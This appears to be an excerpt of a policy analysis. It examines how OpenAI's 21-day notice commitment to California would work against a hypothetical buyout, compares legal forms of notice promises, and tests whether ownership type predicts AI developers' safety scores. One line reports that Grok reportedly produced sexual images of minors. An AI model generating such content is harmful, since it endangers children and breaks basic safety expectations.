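Suppose that in 2027 an invented company, Larch, offers to buy OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's board wants to accept.

| Date | What happens | Effect on the 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 5 March, 5.40 p.m. | The nonprofit submits its notice | None until Monday |
| Monday 8 March | The attorney general's office emails a receipt | They start if the notice is complete |
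| Monday 15 March | Staff discover that the notice omits a rival bid, which the board rejected | They never started |
| Thursday 18 March, noon | The nonprofit supplies the missing facts | Day 0 |
| Monday 22 March | The office hires a bank and an AI testing firm | Day 4 |
| Thursday 1 April | The testing firm reports that Larch plans to halve OpenAI's safety staff | Day 14 |
| Monday 5 April | The attorney general asks the San Francisco Superior Court for a temporary order against the sale | Day 18 |
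| Wednesday 7 April | A judge hears both sides | Day 20 |
| Thursday 8 April | The nonprofit may consent, unless the judge has forbidden it | Day 21 |

The omission delays Larch by ten days, since a complete notice would have let the nonprofit consent on 29 March. But the agreement sets no deadline for the attorney general to call a notice incomplete and names nobody to settle a dispute over whether it is. The nonprofit could insist that its first notice was sufficient and consent on 29 March, and the state would then have to go to court quickly over the missing bid, before anyone had studied Larch's plans.

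Three weeks is a short time for this work. When charities ask for approval of transactions that benefit their own directors, the attorney general's office aims to answer within 60 days of receiving all the material facts. OpenAI's recapitalization closed 18 days after the nonprofit gave its first formal notice on 10 October 2025, but by then Delaware had been reviewing OpenAI's plans for a year, in coordination with California. The two states would have no such head start on a surprise offer, although California's officials might hear of one informally, because the agreement also requires senior PBC executives to be available to them every quarter.

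Federal merger law would give California more time in Larch's case. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the parties to a large acquisition must notify the FTC and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days before closing. If Larch signed on 9 April and filed two weeks later, it could not close until 24 May. California's attorney general could still sue during those extra six and a half weeks, but Larch would already have a signed contract and could demand compensation if the nonprofit backed out.

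If the nonprofit gave up its OpenAI Class N stock without selling anything, there would probably be no merger to report. The nonprofit could consent and lose control on the same day, and California's only warning would be the 21 days' notice.

### What paragraph 19 leaves out

The agreement does not explicitly give the attorney general a veto. It does not require the nonprofit to wait for an answer, and it has no provision that counts silence as approval or refusal. The attorney general "expressly reserves all rights", including the right to sue under charity law, but would have to persuade a judge that the nonprofit's directors were betraying their mission or breaking the agreement.

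California's rules for hospitals are much stricter. A nonprofit generally must give notice and get the attorney general's written consent before transferring a health facility in the state (Cal. Code Regs. tit. 11, § 999.5). In 2015 Kamala Harris, then attorney general, approved the $843 million sale of six Catholic hospitals to Prime Healthcare on condition that most of them keep their emergency rooms and other services for ten years, but Prime withdrew from the deal. Harris could set that condition without first proving anything to a judge, whereas Bonta or a successor would have to go to court to impose a similar one on Larch.

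The agreement also sets no penalty for late notice or failure to give notice. The state's promise not to object to the recapitalization depended on OpenAI's assurances, so a serious breach might let the attorney general reopen the matter. But a court is unlikely to restore the capped-profit company after investors have spent years trading its successor's shares.

The agreement also doesn't define "change of control". As long as the nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors, OpenAI can argue that control has not changed, whoever buys the other shares. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company is seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. The new investors would own about 1.6% of OpenAI, and the nonprofit's stake would shrink from roughly 22.5% to 22.1%.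 Paragraph 19 almost certainly doesn't cover a sale that small, even if the investors set a deadline like SoftBank's, which did more to change OpenAI's structure than any shareholder vote.

A stock-market listing is harder to classify. OpenAI submitted confidential paperwork for one in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), and EconoTimes now expects it in the first half of 2027. Public shareholders would not appoint the directors, so the listing alone probably requires no notice. But companies often rewrite their charters before they list, and paragraph 19 would apply if the new charter materially reduced the rights of OpenAI Class N stock. OpenAI's lawyers would be the first to judge whether a reduction was material.

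A promise of notice before an ownership change might not cover new debt. Suppose OpenAI borrowed $100 billion and pledged its data centres and models as security. Nobody would be buying control on the day of the loan, so the nonprofit would have no clear duty to give notice. If OpenAI later defaulted, the lenders could take over the assets without the nonprofit's consent.

### Notice without a number of days

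Paragraph 11 requires the nonprofit to give California "advance notice" of any material change to the authority of the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model, but it sets no minimum period. California might therefore get perhaps an hour's notice before the nonprofit weakens the committee, although it gets three weeks' notice if OpenAI moves its headquarters to Texas. A judge might interpret "advance" to mean a reasonable time, but the state would have to sue to get that ruling.

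The contract that gives the committee its approval rights has even weaker protection, because paragraph 9 requires that the attorney general receive material amendments to it "promptly", which could be after they take effect.

The promise to Delaware looks equally vague in the Delaware Department of Justice's summary, which mentions only "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance", but that may just be the wording of a press release. Not For Private Gain matches a paragraph of Delaware's full statement with California's 21-day rule, and Obsolete reports that the nonprofit must give both states 21 days' notice.

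### Who can enforce the agreement

In paragraph 24, both sides accept the San Francisco court's authority in advance, so California would not have to argue that it can sue a Delaware nonprofit there. Paragraph 27 sets no end date, and neither side can end the agreement alone. However, OpenAI and a future attorney general could end it together by signing a document, without a hearing or a judge's approval, so the public's protection depends on who is elected attorney general.

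Members of the public almost certainly lack standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim) to enforce paragraph 19. Paragraph 23 limits the agreement's terms to the parties. Courts sometimes let outsiders enforce a contract if the parties meant to give them that right, but they rarely find that intention in government contracts. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), companies had taken federal money to train and employ disadvantaged residents of East Los Angeles but had failed to create the promised jobs. The California Supreme Court held that the residents could not sue, even though the programme was meant to help them.

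An attorney general can let a private person, called a relator, use the state's standing to sue on a charity's behalf. Musk applied to become a relator, but California's attorney general refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), a filing in Musk's lawsuit. Lack of standing was therefore the main obstacle to stopping the restructuring, since, as Obsolete notes, the judge had made clear that she could block it for a plaintiff who had standing.

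There is a good argument for letting only public officials enforce paragraph 19. Musk owned a competing developer, and if any rival or disappointed bidder could sue, OpenAI might face a lawsuit over every funding round. The drawback is that if the responsible official decides not to act, no one else can enforce the promise.

### Notice promises ranked by legal form

The table runs from the weakest form of promise to the strongest. It assumes that the promise covers the sale in question.

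| Form | Who can sue | What a court could do |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Consumer protection authorities, and people who lost something by relying on it | Forbid further deception, or award limited compensation |
| Company policy | The same, and possibly California's attorney general if it is part of a published safety framework | Impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| Contract | The parties, and anyone to whom the contract gives the right | Award damages, or sometimes delay the sale |
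| Charter clause | Stockholders | Delay the sale or declare it void |
| Anthropic's notice to its trust | The trustees, as holders of the Class T share | The same, and the trustees can replace directors without a court |
| Agreement with a state, such as OpenAI's | The attorney general | Forbid the nonprofit's consent |
| Statute with a waiting period | Government agencies | Forbid closing, and fine the parties for each day of a breach |

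OpenAI's arrangement ranks above Anthropic's here because its notice period is four times as long and the attorney general doesn't depend on OpenAI for anything. The opposite ranking would also be reasonable, because Anthropic's trustees can act without persuading a judge.

### Promises made to the public

No leading AI developer appears to have promised the public advance notice of a change of control. If one did so in a blog post, a court would not normally treat the post as a contract, because readers give nothing in return. Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court can still enforce a clear promise if the company should have expected someone to rely on it, that person relied on it and was harmed as a result, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice.

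Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, tried to hold General Motors to its statements about future jobs. The township had granted tax breaks for the company's Willow Run car plant, and it sued when General Motors decided to move the work to Texas. In 1993 a trial judge ordered the company to keep production in Ypsilanti. An appeals court reversed the order that August because it regarded the statements as ordinary boasting by a business seeking a tax break.

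A pledge of "at least 60 days' notice before any sale" would be much clearer than anything General Motors had said, but it would be difficult to find a plaintiff. A researcher who had turned down another job because of the pledge might qualify, but someone who only felt safer because of it would have no loss that a court could measure.

The authorities can enforce deception law without finding such a person. In 2000 Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried to sell its customer list, although its privacy policy had promised never to share customers' details. The FTC sued before any sale went through, and a Disney subsidiary that owned most of Toysmart eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. So a regulator can hold a company to a public promise when its assets change hands.

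The FTC would have a harder case against an AI developer that broke a promise of notice. It would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead customers about something that affected their choices, and few people choose a chatbot because of such a promise. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It may also choose not to act. It sent WhatsApp a warning letter but brought no public case when the company later changed its privacy terms.

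The closest public pledge is in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, where the company promised to publish any change to the policy before it took effect. The promise set no minimum notice period, so Anthropic could have kept it by publishing a change one minute in advance, and it did not cover a sale of the company. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, outsiders had eight days to object before it released the affected model. At that time, no outsider had an obvious right to sue over such a promise.

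### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

That changed in part in January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) began to require large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. It also bars them from misleading the public about whether they do. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million and it trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only the attorney general can seek penalties.

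SB 53 does not require a developer to tell anyone before its ownership changes. A new owner can also rewrite the developer's framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. A buyer that completed its purchase on 1 June and materially weakened the framework on 2 June would have until 2 July to tell the public.

A developer could strengthen its notice pledge by putting it in its SB 53 framework. The attorney general could then argue that the law requires the company to keep the pledge. The company might reply that the law concerns catastrophic risk, not ownership, though frameworks must describe the internal governance that ensures the company follows them. Even if the state won, the penalty for one violation could not exceed $1 million. The company could also delete the pledge before it agreed to a sale, and explain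 the deletion afterwards.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It goes further than SB 53 on ownership by requiring large developers to file a statement that includes who owns them with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Such a register would make it easier to trace a company such as xAI through successive mergers. But its main use is to inform the state who the owners are, and it gives nobody a right to delay a sale.

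### Contracts, charters and Anthropic's trustees

A contract can provide what these statutes lack if it names someone who will enforce it. Ben & Jerry's directors lost most of their case because their contract gave them authority over the social mission but not the right to sue for the company. A developer could avoid that mistake by promising an evaluator such as METR 60 days' notice of a sale and agreeing that the evaluator may ask a court to delay it. Lenders routinely obtain similar protection. Many corporate bonds let holders demand early repayment, at slightly more than face value, if the borrower changes hands.

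Putting the promise of notice in the charter makes it stronger, because Delaware courts can treat a corporate act that violates the charter as void. Stockholders can sue to enforce the clause, but the public can't. The clause also gives no protection if supporters of a sale have enough votes to delete it first, so deleting it needs to require a larger vote than approving the sale.

A charter clause of this kind gives Anthropic's trustees the right to advance notice of certain decisions. Morley and colleagues explain that this right comes with the trustees' Class T stock. Anthropic does not list those decisions in its public description of the trust.

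The post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that the charter in force in 2024 required Anthropic to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before it sold or transferred stock carrying at least half of the total votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he was unsure how much inconvenience that would cause. With the threshold at 50%, this clause would not have required notice if Anthropic had sold 49% of the votes to one buyer. Anthropic has since rewritten its charter for its stock-market listing, so the number of days may have changed.

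If the trustees learned of a sale on a Friday, five calendar days would give them three working days to respond. They could hardly commission an expert report in that time, but they might not need one, because they could replace directors who intended to approve the sale. An attorney general with 21 days has more time but must convince a judge. There is some reason to doubt that the trustees would act in time, since they took many months to fill empty board seats when nothing prevented them.

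### Statutes that make the parties wait

California already requires a nonprofit to notify the attorney general 20 days before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets. The Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in California* reproduces this rule, which is section 5913 of the state's Corporations Code. The California Code of Regulations sets the threshold at 75% of the value of the nonprofit's assets, and a nonprofit can't avoid the rule by splitting one deal into several smaller ones.

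This rule would be a poor substitute for paragraph 19. It may not apply to OpenAI's nonprofit, because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. It also depends on the value of the assets being disposed of, and the nonprofit's control comes from its Class N stock, which could be worth very little on paper compared with its $130 billion of ordinary shares. The nonprofit could therefore give up its power to appoint the PBC's directors while disposing of far less than 75% of its wealth.

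Federal merger rules give strong protection, but to competition rather than safety. In 2026 they covered most acquisitions worth more than about $134 million, and parties that close before the waiting period ends face fines of around $53,000 a day. But the filings are confidential, and the agencies review a merger for its effect on competition. A buyer with no AI business might pass easily, even if it planned to dismiss every safety researcher. Purchases of non-voting shares are exempt, so Amazon and Google can add to their non-voting stock in Anthropic without a filing.

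Delaware law separately requires a company to notify its stockholders at least 20 days before a meeting to vote on a merger. In a listed company such as Anthropic, that notice would quickly become public. Private companies can often avoid the meeting by collecting written consents from enough stockholders.

### Why an order before closing matters more than damages

The two main remedies for a broken notice promise are an injunction, which is a court order to stop or delay the sale, and damages, which the company pays afterwards. Damages would do little for the public, because nobody can put a monetary value on the lost chance to object during a three-week notice period.

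Undoing a completed sale is difficult in any industry. In 2007 a court refused to stop the grocery chain Whole Foods from buying its rival Wild Oats. The FTC won its appeal the next year, but by then Whole Foods had merged the businesses and closed many of the shops. The 2009 settlement required Whole Foods to offer 32 shops for sale, 19 of which had already closed.

An AI developer would be even harder to separate from its buyer. The buyer could copy the weights of the best models the day the sale closed, and a later order to return the company would not guarantee that the buyer had deleted every copy. Researchers who had resigned over the sale might be working for competitors by then.

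The law can make a company pay for failing to give notice without letting courts stop what the company planned to do. The federal WARN Act, for example, has required large American employers since 1989 to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Workers who don't get it can claim up to 60 days' pay and benefits, but the act forbids federal courts to block the layoffs. Some employers pay the money and dismiss people at once.

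A fine large enough to deter the parties from hiding the sale of an AI developer would have to be enormous. Suppose a sale would bring the two sides a combined gain of $50 billion. If the attorney general heard of it beforehand, a court would have a 30% chance of blocking it. If the parties hid it until it closed, a court would have only a 3% chance of undoing it. Hiding the sale would be worth $13.5 billion to them on average, and the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is less than a ten-thousandth of that.

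A judge deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction mainly considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much each side would suffer in the meantime. OpenAI's agreement helps the state on both points. The attorney general could point to a specific breach, such as an incomplete notice, without having to prove that a buyer would be reckless. A three-week delay would also do the parties little harm compared with a sale that no one could reverse. California would not have to post a bond to cover the other side's losses, as a private plaintiff normally would.

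### What notice achieves without a veto

In 2002 the charitable trust that supports the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania planned to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked a county court to stop the sale and won a temporary injunction in early September. Within two weeks the trustees had rejected a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley and abandoned the sale. Fisher had learned of the plan early enough to seek the injunction, and he didn't have to win a full trial.

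The case also shows the danger of giving an elected official this opportunity. Fisher was running for governor, and many people in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion in shareholder wealth and left the school's trust worse off. OpenAI's agreement requires the same 21 days' notice for a move out of California as for a change of mission, so a future attorney general could use paragraph 19 to protect jobs and tax revenue as easily as safety.

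Notice also creates a chance to bargain. A buyer that needs to close by a certain date may accept conditions to avoid even a weak lawsuit, as OpenAI did in 2025 when its investors' deadlines were approaching. California could ask Larch to keep the safety staff for three years, and Larch might agree to avoid a month's delay. This works only if the state's threat to sue is believable. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said after the recapitalization that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom", which Not For Private Gain quotes approvingly, but neither Delaware nor California has yet had to take OpenAI to court.

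Newspapers would probably report the sale of a famous company anyway, so paragraph 19 may be most useful for less visible changes, such as small edits to the PBC's mission or to the rights of OpenAI Class N stock. Outsiders can order a company's charter from the state where it is incorporated, but few do. If xAI had owed an attorney general 21 days' notice before it dropped its benefit status, at least one official would have known in advance.

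## Safety records compared by type of ownership

One developer's history can't show whether ownership matters in general, because its leaders, rivals and luck also affect how it treats its promises. Several groups of researchers have scored many developers on a single scale, and sorting those scores by type of owner gives a rough test. If funding and control largely determine how developers behave, those with the same type of owner should have similar scores.

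### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights from theft and report each model's limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. It answers each question from documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024.

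Two of the researchers scored every company independently, and the whole team then settled their disagreements. The two had differed on 117 of 480 answers, an average of about seven of the 30 questions for each company.

The average score was 52.3%, with a standard deviation of 20.1 percentage points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 83.3%, Google 80%, and Meta and Amazon 66.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so Google was one answer behind OpenAI. That gap means very little, because the scorers differed on seven answers.

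Ten of the companies were listed on a stock exchange and six were private. Both groups averaged about 53%. Within the listed group, scores ran from Apple's 13.3% to Microsoft's 83.3%, so on this measure the differences within a type of ownership are far larger than the difference between types. (These averages include about 47% for Salesforce, which follows from the study's group averages. The study's individual scores for some of the top companies look slightly too high beside those averages, but correcting them would open a gap of less than three points.)

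Legal form predicts the scores no better. Anthropic and Inflection AI were both public benefit corporations (PBCs), yet Inflection scored 36.7%, less than half of Anthropic's score. But Microsoft had hired Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of its staff in March 2024, so Inflection had few people left to write safety documents.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, separates the scores much more clearly than type of ownership does. The six members (OpenAI, Anthropic and four listed companies) averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 39%. Whoever owns it, a company that trains the most advanced models has more dangers to test for, more staff to write up the tests and more outsiders asking to see the results.

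The scoring was generous to companies that publish a lot. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for watermarking them. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company also did the opposite, so Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child abuse material. They also ignored leaks and press reports. OpenAI did not get the point for empowering its safety teams, but press reports that it had withheld promised computing power from its Superalignment team could not have lowered its score.

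### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers a wider range of practices at nine developers. It has 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, press reports and a survey of the companies.

Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, and each decided which indicators mattered most. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

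The table shows these scores alongside those from two other editions, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), and the White House percentages. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a Chinese developer, and Mistral is French.

| Developer | Ownership when scored | White House study, end of 2024 | Index, July 2025 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
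|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with private investors and a trust | 83.3% | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Capped-profit company, then nonprofit-controlled PBC from October 2025 | 83.3% | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed company | 80% (Google) | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Listed company | 66.7% | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Private, then listed from January 2026 | – | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
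| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a listed company | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Founder-controlled, then part of SpaceX from February 2026 | – | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Funded by its founder's hedge fund | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Venture-funded | – | – | – | 0.33 |

Even Anthropic's 2.66 is only a C+. Grades were lower in the first edition, in December 2024. According to United Nations University, Anthropic got a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F. The institute has changed its indicators since then, so the higher grades don't necessarily mean that the companies improved.

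On this scale, scores differ more between types of ownership than within them. In July 2026, the two developers with a legal guardian for their mission, Anthropic and OpenAI, averaged 2.47. The four that belonged to listed companies averaged 1.27. xAI and DeepSeek, each controlled by one founder, averaged 0.56, and Mistral scored 0.33. These four groups account for 83% of the variation in scores, measured by squared distance from the overall average.

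A cruder grouping, with the three developers of the strongest models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) in one group and the other six companies in another, accounts for 85% of the variation in scores, slightly more than grouping by ownership does. Ownership and technical leadership overlap so much among these nine companies that it is impossible to tell from their scores which one matters.

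Comparing only the three leaders avoids much of that problem and shrinks the differences. In July 2026, OpenAI was 0.27 ahead of Google DeepMind and 0.38 behind Anthropic. Google and Meta, both listed companies whose founders control the votes, were 0.69 apart.

### How far the index can be trusted

DeepSeek gives some idea of how much a score can move without a change in ownership. It had the same owner and no outside investors throughout all three editions, yet its score rose by 0.65 in five months and then lost most of that gain in the next seven. The 0.65 gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July 2026 is no larger than that rise. The three leaders' scores have been much steadier than DeepSeek's, though, and the leaders have finished in the same order in all three editions.

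The index is partly circular because one of its indicators, "Company Structure & Mandate", is based on whether a developer's legal form puts safety ahead of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore get credit for their structures, regardless of what they did. The effect seems small. Recalculating the scores from the published letter grades without the whole governance area leaves the three leaders in the same order and reduces Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind from 0.60 to 0.46.

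The experts also judged that indicator partly on old information, because the institute reused its description of Anthropic's trust from the summer of 2025. The institute told them that, under Anthropic's design, the trustees would eventually choose most of the board. It did not mention the seats the trustees had left empty or the resignation in May 2026 that ended their majority, though some of the experts may have known about these anyway.

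Disclosure affects these scores too. The five developers that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Answering counts as an indicator, and a developer that answers can also earn credit for practices it has not published. xAI declined to answer for the first time in the edition where its score fell most. That may have lowered its score somewhat, but the institute's experts had other reasons for low marks, including Grok's reported production of sexual images of minors.

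The index also includes a measure closer to how developers spend their money, a count of published research that could help prevent extreme risks from AI. Between 2023 and May 2026 the institute found 46 items from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba and none from the other four developers. Google DeepMind, which is part of a listed company, therefore had more items than OpenAI. The count does not adjust for a company's size or the quality of its research, and it excludes unpublished safety work.

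*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises a more basic objection to judging developers by their own commitments: developers define the risks, choose the tests, interpret the results and can revise the commitments alone. Experts can give a weak safety policy a low score, but they depend on the developer to tell them whether it followed the policy.

### Meta as a second listed company

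Like Google, Meta funds its AI research with advertising revenue and is controlled by its founders, in Meta's case by Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes. If that combination determined a developer's conduct, the two companies should behave similarly.

The index's expert panel credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and with rewards for people who report dangerous flaws, which helped the company climb from sixth place to fourth. But the panel objected that Meta's board has no power over model releases under the framework, and that Meta had enforced an agreement forbidding criticism of the company. The panel was also concerned that it could not tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent.

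Other researchers rank the two companies differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers' written policies against 65 criteria and gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18% and the highest score was 34%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers safety research and other practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% but Meta only 5%. Meta's written policy was evidently about as good as Google's, but Meta did less in the other areas that AI Lab Watch considers. A comparison of listed and private developers could therefore give different results on the two scales.

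Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers a longer period, but measures only what developers disclose. Among six developers that it scored in both 2023 and 2025, Meta fell from first place to fifth, OpenAI fell from second to sixth, and Anthropic rose from fifth to second. Zuckerberg controlled Meta throughout, and Anthropic remained a privately funded public benefit corporation, so their changes in rank must be due mainly to something other than the type of ownership, such as changes in competition or leadership.

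### Lévesque's comparison

Lévesque compares companies' conduct with their stated missions rather than scoring them. The comparison, published by the AI Now Institute in November 2026, covers Google, an ordinary for-profit corporation; OpenAI, which has had several legal forms; and Anthropic, which combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. Because OpenAI has changed form, it can be compared with its earlier self as well as with the other two companies.

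Lévesque argues that all three companies must keep raising capital to train and run their models, and cites Anthropic's operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Lévesque doubts that a company under that pressure has the incentives to put a public mission first, and concludes that when the mission conflicts with financial interest, all three choose financial interest. In *Coming Soon*, two weeks before Anthropic's listing, Lévesque (2026) predicted that stock listings would weaken the mission further but also give critics new means of pressure through shareholder activism and securities law.

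The index's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to stop development at dangerous thresholds. Two of the four developers had bodies meant to protect their missions, and two belonged to ordinary listed companies. Corporate structure therefore made no visible difference to the most expensive type of safety pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

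But the four also compete with one another, and a developer that fears losing to a rival will drop the same promises as one that fears its investors. Their similar behaviour therefore doesn't show that money was the cause. DeepSeek doesn't fit Lévesque's explanation well, because it had no outside investors when the institute collected its evidence and still received an F. Google did not need outside money for AI when it dropped its weapons pledge.

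Lévesque's conclusion is also too strong in covering "any" conflict, and is more accurate as a description of what usually happens. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, risking billions of dollars in revenue, and after its listing it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Both decisions may have had some commercial benefit, but a company that always chose its financial interest probably would not have taken either risk.

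Weiss (2026) is similarly sceptical on theoretical grounds, arguing that outsiders appointed to protect a start-up's mission often lack the leverage or expertise to stand up to its founders and investors. Weiss deliberately avoids judging such appointments by the records of OpenAI and Anthropic. As ECGI's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* explains, two companies are too small a sample for general conclusions, even if outside observers had all the information they needed.

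### The best evidence that structure matters

The Pentagon dispute is the closest thing to a controlled comparison because, in the first half of 2026, the same customer sought broadly similar rights from several developers. Anthropic refused terms that would have allowed every lawful use of its models, while OpenAI, Google and xAI reached agreements with the Pentagon. Refusing had real consequences for Anthropic, so the decision is stronger evidence of its commitment than a well-written policy would be.

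Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that the structures of Anthropic and OpenAI may help explain their different responses. Anthropic's operating company exists mainly to pursue a social mission. At OpenAI, the business increasingly earns money for the foundation to give away, starting with $25 billion for health, disease research and protection against AI's risks. An executive at a company structured like OpenAI could sincerely believe that a profitable contract serves the mission, because part of the profit will pay for charitable work.

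This is plausible, but nobody has reported that Anthropic's trustees or the directors they chose caused the refusal. Dario Amodei announced it, and he might have refused at a company without such a trust. OpenAI's charter already required its directors to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, and OpenAI still signed. Google's stance on military work had also changed since 2018 without any change of control. The dispute is good evidence that developers differ in what they will give up, but weaker evidence that their structures explain the difference.

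The index also offers some support. If its nine scores were assigned at random, Anthropic and OpenAI would take the top two places only once in 36 tries, so their lead is probably not luck. But it is hard to attribute that lead to ownership, because they differ from most of the others in many other ways.

### Founders who chose both the structure and the pledges

Anthropic's founders created the trust and published their first promise to pause in the same year. People who worry about AI risk are likely to do both. The company could score well because of its founders' convictions, even if the trust had never influenced a decision. In the earlier inequality, a high V would have produced both the trust and the good record.

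A fair test needs a structure that the founders did not choose. OpenAI's recapitalization comes closest, since two attorneys general shaped its safeguards, including the safety committee's power to halt a release. Between July 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI's index score rose by 0.18, while Google DeepMind's rose by 0.25 with no change of ownership. So the scores are no evidence that the new structure improved OpenAI's conduct. But an improvement might not show up in the scores, because a committee that stops one dangerous launch a year could leave most of the 37 indicators unchanged.

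Changes of ownership make other comparisons difficult. xAI's score fell after SpaceX bought the company, but xAI also stopped answering the survey at that time. Z.ai's score fell by 0.24 after the company listed in Hong Kong, but it had risen by 0.50 while the company was private, so a change of 0.24 may mean little. A single score can also cover conduct under two owners, because each edition's evidence includes policies and incidents from earlier years.

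More data of the same kind would not soon show whether ownership affects safety scores. If one type of ownership raised a developer's score by half a letter grade, and scores within each type varied as much as the nine scores do now, researchers would need about 45 developers of each type for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There are far fewer than 90 developers of advanced AI. Grading the same nine every six months adds much less information than grading new ones, because most of the evidence and most of the experts stay the same.

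Following one developer through a change of ownership is more promising, if researchers compare it with similar developers whose ownership did not change. The next edition of the index should be the first to grade Anthropic as a listed company. Google DeepMind is a natural comparison because it has belonged to a listed company since 2014. Anthropic's score has moved by only 0.03 across the last three editions, so a fall of half a point would deserve attention if Google DeepMind's score held steady, though a fall of 0.1 would not.
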